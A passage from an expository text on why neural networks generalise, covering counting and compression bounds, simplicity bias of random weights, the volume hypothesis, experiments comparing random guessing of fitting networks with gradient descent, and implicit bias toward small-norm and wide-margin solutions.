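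A perfect fit is weaker evidence that a rule will be right about new examples when more rules had a chance to achieve it. Suppose a rule for labelling photographs is wrong 5% of the time. The probability that it gets 100 randomly chosen photographs right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If one rule, chosen in advance, passes this test, that is good evidence that its error is below 5%. But someone who tests a million rules with a 5% error rate should expect about 5,900 to pass by luck.

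A short calculation turns this into a general guarantee. Before looking at the examples, we give every possible rule a prior probability p, with the priors adding up to at most 1. The priors don't have to express anyone's beliefs. We then choose a small number δ, the total risk of being misled that we will accept, and allot p × δ of that risk to each rule.

A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of new cases fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If we set e^(−εn) equal to the rule's share of the risk, pδ, and solve for ε, we get

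ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A rule whose true error is larger than the formula gives for its p fits all the examples with probability less than pδ. The shares pδ add up to at most δ, so the probability that any such rule fits is also at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the examples has a true error no larger than the formula gives for its p.

For 10,000 examples and a 1% risk that the limit is wrong, a rule that fits them all and has a prior of 2^−100 has an error of at most about 0.7%. For a rule that also fits them all but has a prior of 2^−10,000, the limit is about 69%. That is useless if there are only two labels, since a coin flip is wrong only 50% of the time. The limits differ only because the rules had different priors before anyone looked at the data.

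The same calculation shows what goes wrong with random labels. There are 2^10,000 ways to give one of two labels to each of 10,000 photographs. Every rule agrees with exactly one of these labellings, so the rules that fit a given labelling have a combined prior of 2^−10,000 on average. However we distribute the priors, the rules that fit a random labelling nearly always have priors too small for the bound to be useful. The bound can still be useful for real labels, because a rule with a high prior may fit them.

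The bound holds for all rules at once, so it does not matter whether gradient descent, mutation or luck found the one that fits. Whether the proposal claim or the feedback claim is true therefore does not, by itself, affect whether the result can be trusted. The bound also does not help anyone find a rule. In the lamp problem with 30 switches, any subset of the switches may matter, so there are 2^30 possible rules. If all have the same prior, about 2,540 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 1% for any subset that fits, yet gradient descent made no progress on this problem.

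### What the number of tries reveals

Guess and check, the purest form of trial and error, draws random weights, tests whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it does not. If each draw has probability p of producing the correct rule, the procedure needs at most about 1/p draws on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe 1/p as the size of an "effective hypothesis class", the set of candidates the procedure in effect chooses from.

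The draws do not depend on the examples, so we can treat the candidates as a list written beforehand. For a list of T candidates, the limit on the error is (ln T + ln(1/δ))/n. If one of the first million random networks fits 10,000 examples, its error is at most about 0.18%, again with a 1% risk of being misled. A million tries would almost certainly fail to fit random labels, because each network's chance of matching 10,000 of them is 2^−10,000.

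A fit that turns up after relatively few blind tries is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern. The number of tries can be enormous and still count as relatively few, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of T. The 0.7% guarantee would still hold for a fit found after 2^100 draws, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, which is more than any computer could make. Trying enough things will eventually turn up one that works by accident, as people who distrust trial and error often suspect, but for 10,000 examples that would take something close to 2^10,000 tries.

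This way of counting works only if the tries are blind. A procedure that uses the examples to correct its errors can fit any labels in a modest number of steps, as the networks in the random-label experiment did. So we can't substitute the number of gradient steps for T, and we need another way to find out whether the rule a network learned by gradient descent had a high prior.

### Why random weights favour simple rules

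Even if every setting of a network's weights is equally likely, some functions can be more likely than others. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example that contains no network. Suppose a string of 1,000 random bits describes a rule, and the computer that reads it stops at the first code for "END". If a rule has a 20-bit description including the code, the other 980 bits can be anything, so the probability of drawing that rule is at least 2^−20. A rule whose description uses all 1,000 bits may have a probability of only 2^−1,000. Simple rules are more likely because many strings describe the same one. This advantage disappears if we draw only from strings that end with the code and contain no unused bits.

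Unused units in a network are like the unused bits in the string. If all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it have no effect and can take any value. Consider a network with ten inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output. It has 12,001 weights, including one adjustable constant for each hidden unit and for the output. Suppose a network with only five hidden units would label everything correctly. The large network computes the same function if five particular units copy the small network and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 1,056 weights and leaves 10,945 free.

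If each weight can take four values, the probability of drawing such a network is at least 4^−1,056, or 2^−2,112. That is far too small for anyone to find one by guessing, but only its logarithm counts towards the number of examples. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a network drawn at random from all those that fit has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds

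(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

In our example, about 30,000 examples are enough for an error below 5%, with a 1% risk of missing that target. If we ignored the unused units and treated all settings of the 12,001 weights as different rules, we would need about 333,000. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, among networks that fit the examples, the share that generalises badly shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

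Even if training picked at random among the networks that fit the examples, the result would usually generalise well whenever a small enough network can explain the data. The preference for networks that generalise would then come from how the architecture turns weights into functions, and training would not have to add a preference of its own.

### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the effect directly. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and so 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. If all these functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion random networks would almost certainly not contain the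 same function twice.

Some functions appeared repeatedly in the researchers' samples, which contained up to ten billion networks. The frequencies followed a simple formula, under which the most common function should appear about 1% of the time. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that each one's string of 128 outputs could be compressed to a much shorter description.

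For larger networks, where counting is impossible, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probabilities with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. They then calculated upper limits on the error for networks trained on 10,000 images from two classes. For handwritten digits, one network had a true error of 2.3% and a limit of 13.4%. For CIFAR-10, its true error was 32.0% and its limit 48.5%, while a plainer network had a limit of 51.8%, slightly worse than the 50% error expected from guessing. The limits were loose, but they rose with the true error when the researchers randomised more of the labels. They also depend on the assumption that gradient-based training finds each function that fits the examples about as often as random sampling would, for which the paper has only limited evidence from the small network.

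A preference for simple functions has to be strong to matter, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of description, so if each bit made a function only slightly less likely, complex functions would still dominate. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a bias that exactly cancels this growth. They varied the bias by changing how the random weights are drawn, which can move a network from an "ordered" to a "chaotic" regime. They used each function's resulting probability and its error on the data to predict accurately which functions networks trained with SGD would compute. Pakman and colleagues, summarising this work, report that moving towards the chaotic regime weakened the bias and harmed generalisation. Mingard and colleagues attribute good performance to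 the bias together with structured data.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

Much of Buzaglo and colleagues' analysis requires each weight to take one of a fixed list of values that includes zero. With continuous weights, the probability that any given weight is exactly zero is zero, so their way of counting no longer works. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes both restrictions for deep networks of a common type.

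A large network can copy a small one and switch off its surplus units without setting any weight exactly to zero. Each unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so a strongly negative constant in that sum keeps the unit off as long as its incoming weights are small enough. Its outgoing weights can then take any value. The weights that copy the small network can also vary slightly, provided the small changes do not add up to a large change in the output. The settings that meet all these conditions fill a considerable volume in the space of weights.

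Suppose that a network with d layers of w units can explain the data, while the network in use has D layers of W units. If we draw its weights at random from all the settings that fit n examples, its error is at most roughly

w × d × W × D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Here "error" means the probability that the output for a new input is off by more than a chosen tolerance. Doubling the width of the large network doubles this limit, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The limit applies to every small network that explains the data, so nobody has to know the smallest one in advance.

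If m of the labels are wrong, the limit increases by roughly m × W × d / n. A network that fits wrong labels can still be right almost everywhere else. In their proof, Madhow and Wang take a small network that follows the correct rule and add narrow spikes that change its output only at the mislabelled points. They do not expect random fitting networks to work exactly like this. The construction shows only that a fairly simple fit exists, and the rest of the counting argument is unchanged. However, if a constant share of the labels is wrong, the limit does not fall to zero as the number of examples grows.

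Madhow and Wang acknowledge that choosing a fitting network at random is an unrealistic way to learn. They study it because any generalisation it produces must come from the architecture. Their theorem and that of Buzaglo and colleagues also require that some small network explains the data, which is hard to check for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their theorem would account for a 30% error on ImageNet in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, if a network one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights, labelled every image correctly. They point out that standard training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

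The more general idea, known as the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the examples, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. Pakman and colleagues regard this as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a rival explanation. Volume alone cannot explain generalisation, because whether a fitting network generalises depends on the correct answers for new cases. An architecture's bias towards simple functions, however, exists before there are any data. Experiments that compare random fitting networks with trained ones have given conflicting results.

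### Bounds from the size of a file

For a network that somebody has already trained, there is a more direct way to show that its rule had a high prior. We can choose a method of compression before training and give each possible network a prior that depends on its compressed size, roughly 2^−C for a file of C bits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out the procedure: train the network with any method, measure its error on the training examples, compress it, and insert the size of the file into the bound. He uses a version that also covers networks with some training errors. The error on new cases then exceeds the training error by at most

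√((ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network that compresses to one megabyte takes up about eight million bits. With a million independent examples, the formula gives more than 100%, which is useless. With a billion, it gives about 5 percentage points. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a very large network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to prove, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

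The bounds are harder to apply to language models, because the words of a text depend on one another and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues adapted the bounds to deal with both problems and obtained non-vacuous guarantees (better than guessing would give) for models with up to billions of weights. He adds that recent bounds become tighter as models grow, since larger models often compress to smaller files after training. The theorems on random fitting networks do not predict this, because their limits slowly get worse as networks grow. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

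Wilson argues more broadly that the random-label experiment never required anyone to rethink generalisation. He reproduces its main features with a polynomial of order 150, a curve with 151 adjustable coefficients, using a fitting procedure that penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. When the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is straight, although the polynomial could pass through them in countless other ways. When the points are pure noise, the curve bends as much as needed to fit them all. Wilson calls such a preference a "soft inductive bias" because it favours simple solutions without ruling out others.

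Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson replies that the size of the compressed file is such a measure. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a measure of generalisation must distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels. The size of the compressed file meets this requirement. Older theories fail it because they are based only on the set of functions a network can express, which is the same in both cases.

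Wilson has the stronger argument on the mathematics, since the bounds are decades old and consistent with the experiment. But a bound can be calculated only after someone has trained and compressed a network. It can then certify that the network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training on real photographs produces a compressible network. Wilson's explanation relies partly on Goldblum and colleagues' finding that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low complexity. That finding is empirical, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for the next task.

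### New sources and other tasks

The counting bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. If every cat in the training photographs sits on a sofa and no other animal does, the rule "an animal on a sofa is a cat" is simple and fits perfectly. It will also do well on test photographs from the same collection, but it will fail on cats in gardens. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to problems as hard as vision are suspect because they probably rely on superficial features of this kind. Part of its remedy is to use a deliberately limited network to detect such shortcuts in a data set. A strong simplicity bias can therefore be harmful when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in.

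The other restriction is that no preference among rules is right for every task. In the toy case of ears and tails, there are four kinds of animal and 16 ways to divide them into cats and other animals. The two examples settle only the long-tailed kinds, which leaves four possible divisions. Two of these make the short-tailed animal with pointed ears a cat, and two do not, so a program that treats all divisions alike has no basis for choosing either answer. The program with nine descriptions could at least conclude that a short-tailed animal with round ears is not a cat, but only because none of its descriptions that fitted the examples made that animal a cat.

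Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs such biases to go beyond its examples at all. The no-free-lunch theorems, associated mainly with the mathematician David Wolpert, generalise the arithmetic of the toy case. Averaged over every possible labelling of the cases outside the training set, all learning methods are equally accurate on those cases, at 50% when there are two labels. A method that does better on some tasks must therefore do worse on others. Valle Pérez and colleagues observed this weakness in their seven-input network, which generalised poorly when the target function was complex. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but they may be less common among the problems people want to solve.

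## Would networks found by pure guessing generalise as well?

Guess and check draws random networks until one fits the training data. The networks it finds are a random sample of all the networks that fit, so their accuracy on new examples shows how much generalisation the architecture provides without gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture provides most of the generalisation, because weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data.

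Even if networks that fit the training data are too rare to find by guessing, most of them may still generalise well.

### Calculating what guessing would find

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, worked out what pure guessing would find without actually guessing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They did this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images with two labels, and only about one in 10^25 of these contains three or fewer mistakes.

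Mingard and colleagues approximated random choice by treating the network as infinitely wide, which replaces guessing with a formula, and drew another million labellings from that formula. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of each sample. The average error was 1.61% for random choice and 1.88% for SGD. They found similar agreement between the two methods for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. They concluded that most of the preference for networks that generalise exists before training starts.

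The researchers offer an informal explanation for why SGD should reach the same labellings as random sampling. Each labelling has a region of weight settings that produce it, and these regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Training is likely to reach a labelling with an enormous region from many starting points. If that is right, the agreement between the two methods should weaken when the regions differ less in size. It did weaken when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, with an average error of 5.8% for random sampling and 13.4% for SGD.

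The study's main weakness is that it assumes infinitely wide networks, and later critics point out that real networks are finite. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all, which they attribute mainly to the architecture. They treat how tuning improves generalisation as a separate question. Tuning can still affect the error more than the small difference they found between SGD and random choice. With a different loss function and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

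### Real guessing, with at most 32 examples

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it by guessing networks at random. Guessed and trained networks with similar training losses had similar test errors. They concluded that any bias SGD adds is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In one test, they used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3% while guessing stayed about the same.

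The size of the starting weights affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs. The usual loss for classification depends on how far the correct output is ahead of the other. If it leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13, but if it leads by 20, the loss is about two billionths. A network with large outputs therefore has almost no loss left once its labels are right. The slopes of the loss nearly vanish and SGD effectively stops, even if a small change to an image would still flip its label. Guessing doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in these networks by the same positive number multiplies both outputs equally, so the predicted label stays the same.

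The loss is a poor basis for comparing networks that fit the training data, because larger weights can lower it without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues had corrected for this by dividing the outputs by a measure of the weights' overall size. Peleg and Hein instead divided them by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, which is more closely related to how much an image must change before its predicted label flips. The new correction reversed one result. At equal corrected loss, guessed networks seemed to generalise better with width under the original correction, but worse under the new one.

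Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction. Increasing width improved the networks trained with SGD but hardly changed the guessed ones. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, and it either harmed the SGD-trained networks or made little difference to them. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth, at least with so few examples, to the architecture.

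They also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks made no training errors, but their loss was above zero, so SGD could still reduce it. Almost all of them improved on test images, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from an ordinary start. This contradicts the selection claim, at least for these tasks, because training moved from one network that fit the training data to another that also fit it but generalised better.

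The experiments covered only two classes at a time, with at most 32 examples for digits and 24 for photographs, because guessing takes too long with more classes or examples.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy, since there are far too many to list. They call the logarithm of this number the entropy. The same methods work on neural networks, with weights in place of atoms. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of them to a small network that had to classify points arranged in spirals. Among the weight settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

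In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied a related method to more varied tasks. They used simulated molecular motion to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. The training sets included 40 points, 730 houses, 250 MNIST images and 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did as well as or better than those trained with carefully tuned SGD, which they call the high-entropy advantage. This advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it faded at a width of 1,000 units.

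Related studies of arithmetic tasks found cases where gradient training did clearly worse. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares a trained network to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as glass. In tasks with grokking, gradient methods can reduce the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a solution that does not generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the arithmetic, while those trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD, fell to about 75%.

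These results conflict with Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples might explain the difference, so they tested the range between a few dozen and several hundred. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Such a network has a finite number of possible settings, so "volume" can be measured by counting them. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 settings.

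They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau method, which the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001. For example, suppose there are 1,000 settings, 990 in a common group and 10 in a rare one. A program that jumps between settings at random spends only 1% of its time in the rare group. Now suppose it always accepts a jump from the common group to the rare one, but accepts a jump back with probability 10/990. It then spends half its time in each group, because it seldom enters the rare group but stays there much longer.

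The program starts without the numbers 990 and 10, so it has to estimate them. It begins with equal estimates for both groups and multiplies a group's estimate by a fixed factor whenever it spends a step there. The acceptance rule uses these estimates, so the more often the program has been in a group, the less likely it is to return. Once it spends about equal time in both groups, the ratio of the estimates is close to the true ratio of 99 to 1. The program then repeats the process with smaller and smaller factors to make the estimates more precise.

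In the network experiments, a group consisted of all weight settings with the same number of correct training labels and nearly the same test accuracy. At each step, the program flipped the signs of a few weights, typically three to nine, and counted the correct labels again. It covered networks with zero to five training errors. Networks with several errors are far more common than those with none, so the estimates for their groups grew quickly and pushed the program towards the rarer networks. The program could therefore approach a perfect fit one label at a time, whereas guess and check has to get all the labels right at once.

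To save time, Pakman and colleagues restricted each run to a range of test accuracy 10 percentage points wide around the most common value. They divided this range into overlapping parts, and a separate program explored each part, occasionally exchanging networks with its neighbours. The method uses the test labels to sort networks into groups, so it can measure fitting networks but could not be used to train them. The resulting curve shows how the number of fitting networks varies with test accuracy. It falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that a fitting network drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to the peak.

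### Random choice against gradient descent

Pakman and colleagues tested three networks (the base model, one with an extra layer, and one about twice as wide) on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing labels at random would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the most common fitting networks, then the average for networks trained with full gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step.

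| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

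A network picked at random from those that fit the training images does far better than chance on new ones. With 60 examples of each digit, the base model gets three quarters of new digits right, although its weights were selected only for fitting the 600 training images. So even if the selection claim were true for this network, a good score on new images would not be luck.

Gradient descent still did better in all 18 comparisons. For the base model on MNIST, its lead shrank from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The lead also shrank for most other combinations, but for the deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. That exception may be due to chance, because the trained networks' accuracy in this case varied by about 4 to 6 points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues used SGD with small batches instead, the gap widened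 slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

The gap shrinks partly because it is measured in percentage points, and two methods that both approach 100% accuracy must also approach each other. With 30 MNIST examples, the random base model made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This error ratio was higher with 600 examples than with 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes is therefore correct for differences in accuracy, but on MNIST the advantage grew when measured by the ratio of errors.

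The curves also became narrower as the training sets grew. With few examples, the networks that fit the training data vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, these networks differ less in accuracy, so the training method can make less difference. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the biases of the architecture and the training method as complementary, with the training method mattering most when data are scarce.

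The random batches in SGD do not seem to explain why gradient training does better than guessing. Full gradient descent, which does not use random batches, was more accurate on average than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases.

### Why the studies disagree

The size of the training set explains some of the conflict. Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD with 16 examples, and Mingard and colleagues found none with 10,000. Mingard and colleagues also found that SGD and random choice agreed much more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

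It can't be the whole explanation, however. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using many examples, but the MNIST one used only 250. With 300 MNIST examples, Pakman and colleagues found that random choice scored 8 to 17 points below full gradient descent.

The studies also differ in what they count as a fit. Guess and check and the Wang–Landau study accept any network that classifies every training example correctly, even if only barely. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss, which usually requires the correct output to score clearly higher than the others. The main comparison by Mingard and colleagues likewise required outputs close to target values. A stricter condition may exclude many of the fitting networks that generalise badly, which would make random choice among the rest look better. This probably isn't the full explanation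 either, because Peleg and Hein found that even briefly trained networks did better than guessed ones with the same corrected loss.

Badly tuned SGD can make random choice look good, as the dispute over starting weights showed. Gradient training was also harder in Pakman and colleagues' experiments because each weight could only be +1 or −1 and so could not change in small steps. They kept a continuous copy of each weight, updated the copy, and ran the network with only the copy's sign. Their results therefore do not show how large the gap would be for ordinary networks with the same number of examples.

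The studies also disagree about width. Peleg and Hein found that width hardly affected guessed networks, but in Pakman and colleagues' experiments the wider network did slightly better than the base model in five of six comparisons under random choice. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the particular networks and data sets.

### The number of guesses needed

A typical network that fits the training data may generalise reasonably well, but finding one by guessing is impractical for all but the smallest training sets. If random networks assigned two classes like coin flips, one in 65,536 would fit 16 examples, one in about 4.3 billion would fit 32, and one in about 18 billion billion would fit 64. Each program in the Wang–Landau study checked about 1.5 million networks an hour. Even at a thousand times that speed, 18 billion billion guesses would take about 1.4 million years.

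Real labels follow patterns, and random networks tend to compute simple functions, so a random network can be more likely to fit real labels than labels set by coin flips. But Peleg and Hein found that the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of examples. The Wang–Landau curves show only the relative frequency of different test accuracies among networks that fit the training data, so they don't give the odds of guessing such a network for larger training sets.

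Measuring those curves for the base model on MNIST took 274 hours with 300 examples and 304 hours with 600, on machines with four or six graphics processors. The wider network needed 645 hours with 600 examples, or almost four weeks. These times are for mapping a whole range of networks very precisely, so using small random changes to find one network that fits the data would take much less time. Whitelam and colleagues' mutation experiments show that trial and error can be practical when it builds on earlier successes, whereas guess and check discards everything after each failure.

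In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. To estimate the region's size, they moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and measured how far they could go in each before the predictions changed by more than a small amount. The estimated probability was about one in 10^360,000,000.

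This is the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like that trained model. Someone guessing would accept any model that predicted text equally well, and there may be a vast number of those in other regions of weight space. The probability of guessing an equally good model is therefore higher, though we can't tell from the estimate by how much. The volume hypothesis does not depend on this probability, because it compares networks that fit the training data only with one another. Nearly all of them could generalise even if they filled a negligible share of weight space.

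### From small networks to large ones

The Wang–Landau study shows that random choice among fitting networks can produce substantial generalisation, and that gradient descent can improve on it. It does not show how much each contributes to generalisation in a large model. The largest network had 151,862 binary weights, while large language models have billions of weights with many possible values. The gap between the two methods had not closed at 600 examples, and three training-set sizes are too few to predict how large it would be with millions. Pakman and colleagues write that they aimed only to isolate effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not to model modern large-scale training directly.

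The comparison needs changing for language models. Several different words can often follow the same passage, so a model cannot predict every word of a large body of text correctly, and its loss stays well above zero. This leaves no obvious set of networks that fit the data, so researchers would have to compare models whose loss is below a chosen threshold. The disagreement between the existing studies suggests that the choice of threshold could affect the answer.

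The region of weights around a trained network can be measured in larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and the other to do well on the training images but badly on a separate set of images. The second version generalised worse, and its region was smaller at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of the training, however, its region was the larger of the two. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the two versions' performance on new images also clearly diverged.

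Scherlis and Belrose think their results are broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They reject the hypothesis's strongest form, in which training picks each network that fits the training data exactly as often as random choice would. Within a single valley of the loss, gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, so its end points are not spread evenly over the low-loss region. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending up in a given valley is proportional to its volume.

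## What does gradient descent add beyond finding a fit?

Richard Sutton, Barto's collaborator, thinks gradient descent adds nothing beyond finding a fit. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but if there are several solutions, nothing in the algorithm favours the ones that generalise well. When a trained network does generalise, Sutton credits the researchers, who try different things until they find one that works.

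This states the selection claim explicitly. Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple addition to Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require many different techniques. Sutton replied that nobody knows what such models have seen in training, and that finding the only possible solution doesn't count as generalisation. His second reply is weaker than his first, because a network that can memorise random labels could also memorise the answers to its training problems, so a general method is never the only way to fit them. If the network also solves problems that are really new, something must have led training to that fit rather than another.

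### One equation with two unknowns

The simplest test needs two weights and one training example. Suppose the prediction is w1 times the first input plus w2 times the second, and the example has the inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. A perfect fit then requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). They give different predictions for new inputs. For (0, 1), these three pairs predict 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

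Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is the error times 1 for w1 and the error times 2 for w2. The first error is −5, so the slopes are −5 and −10, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, which halves the error, and the next step moves the weights to (0.75, 1.5). The second slope is always twice the first, so the weights stay on the line where w2 is twice w1. This line meets the line of perfect fits only at (1, 2), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights: 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0).

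Guess and check has no such restriction. Suppose it draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, and accepts only pairs that fit almost perfectly. The accepted pairs average (1, 2), but about a third of them predict less than −0.2 or more than 4.2 for the input (0, 1). The training example does not determine how to divide the total between the two weights, so guessing leaves the division to chance, while gradient descent only makes changes based on the example.

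The same holds for linear predictors with any number of weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that when there are many perfect fits and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent starting with all weights at zero converges to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the update rule, not from a term in the loss.

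Which solution the algorithm reaches depends on the starting point and the exact update rule. From (4, 0), gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4), the perfect fit closest to where it started. Adam divides each slope by a running measure of its recent size, so in this example it moves both weights equally and, from (0, 0), ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Sutton is therefore wrong if he means that the algorithm favours no solution over the others. He could still reply that nothing in the example makes 2 a better prediction than 0 for the input (0, 1).

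### The widest margin

The usual loss for classification shrinks as the correct label's lead grows, but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets all its training labels right, larger weights in the same direction lower the loss, so gradient descent has no zero-loss solution to converge to. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights grow without limit while their direction, which alone determines the predicted labels, converges to the one with the widest margin. This direction leaves the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares it to the smallest solution in the previous example, because each is one particular choice among infinitely many that fit.

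For example, suppose the training data consist of a cat at the point (1, 0) and a dog at (0, −1). The classifier labels a point as a cat if w1 times its first coordinate plus w2 times its second is positive, and as a dog if it is negative. The weights (10, 1) classify both animals correctly, but the boundary passes within 0.1 of the dog. The weights (1, 1) also classify both correctly, and the boundary is about 0.71 away from each. A new animal at (0.5, −1) scores 4 with the first weights, which makes it a cat, and −0.5 with the second, which makes it a dog.

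Suppose training starts at (10, 1), where both training labels are already right, and uses a simplified loss, e^(−w1) + e^(−w2). The slope is about −0.37 for w2 and only about −0.00005 for w1, so at first almost all the change is in w2. With a learning rate of 1, the weights are about (10.0, 6.9) after 1,000 steps and (10.7, 10.0) after 22,000. The label of the new animal changes from cat to dog after roughly 150 steps.

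The same thing happens when there are many examples. The loss on an example falls exponentially as its score rises, so the loss is by far the steepest on the examples nearest the boundary, and eventually they alone determine the direction.

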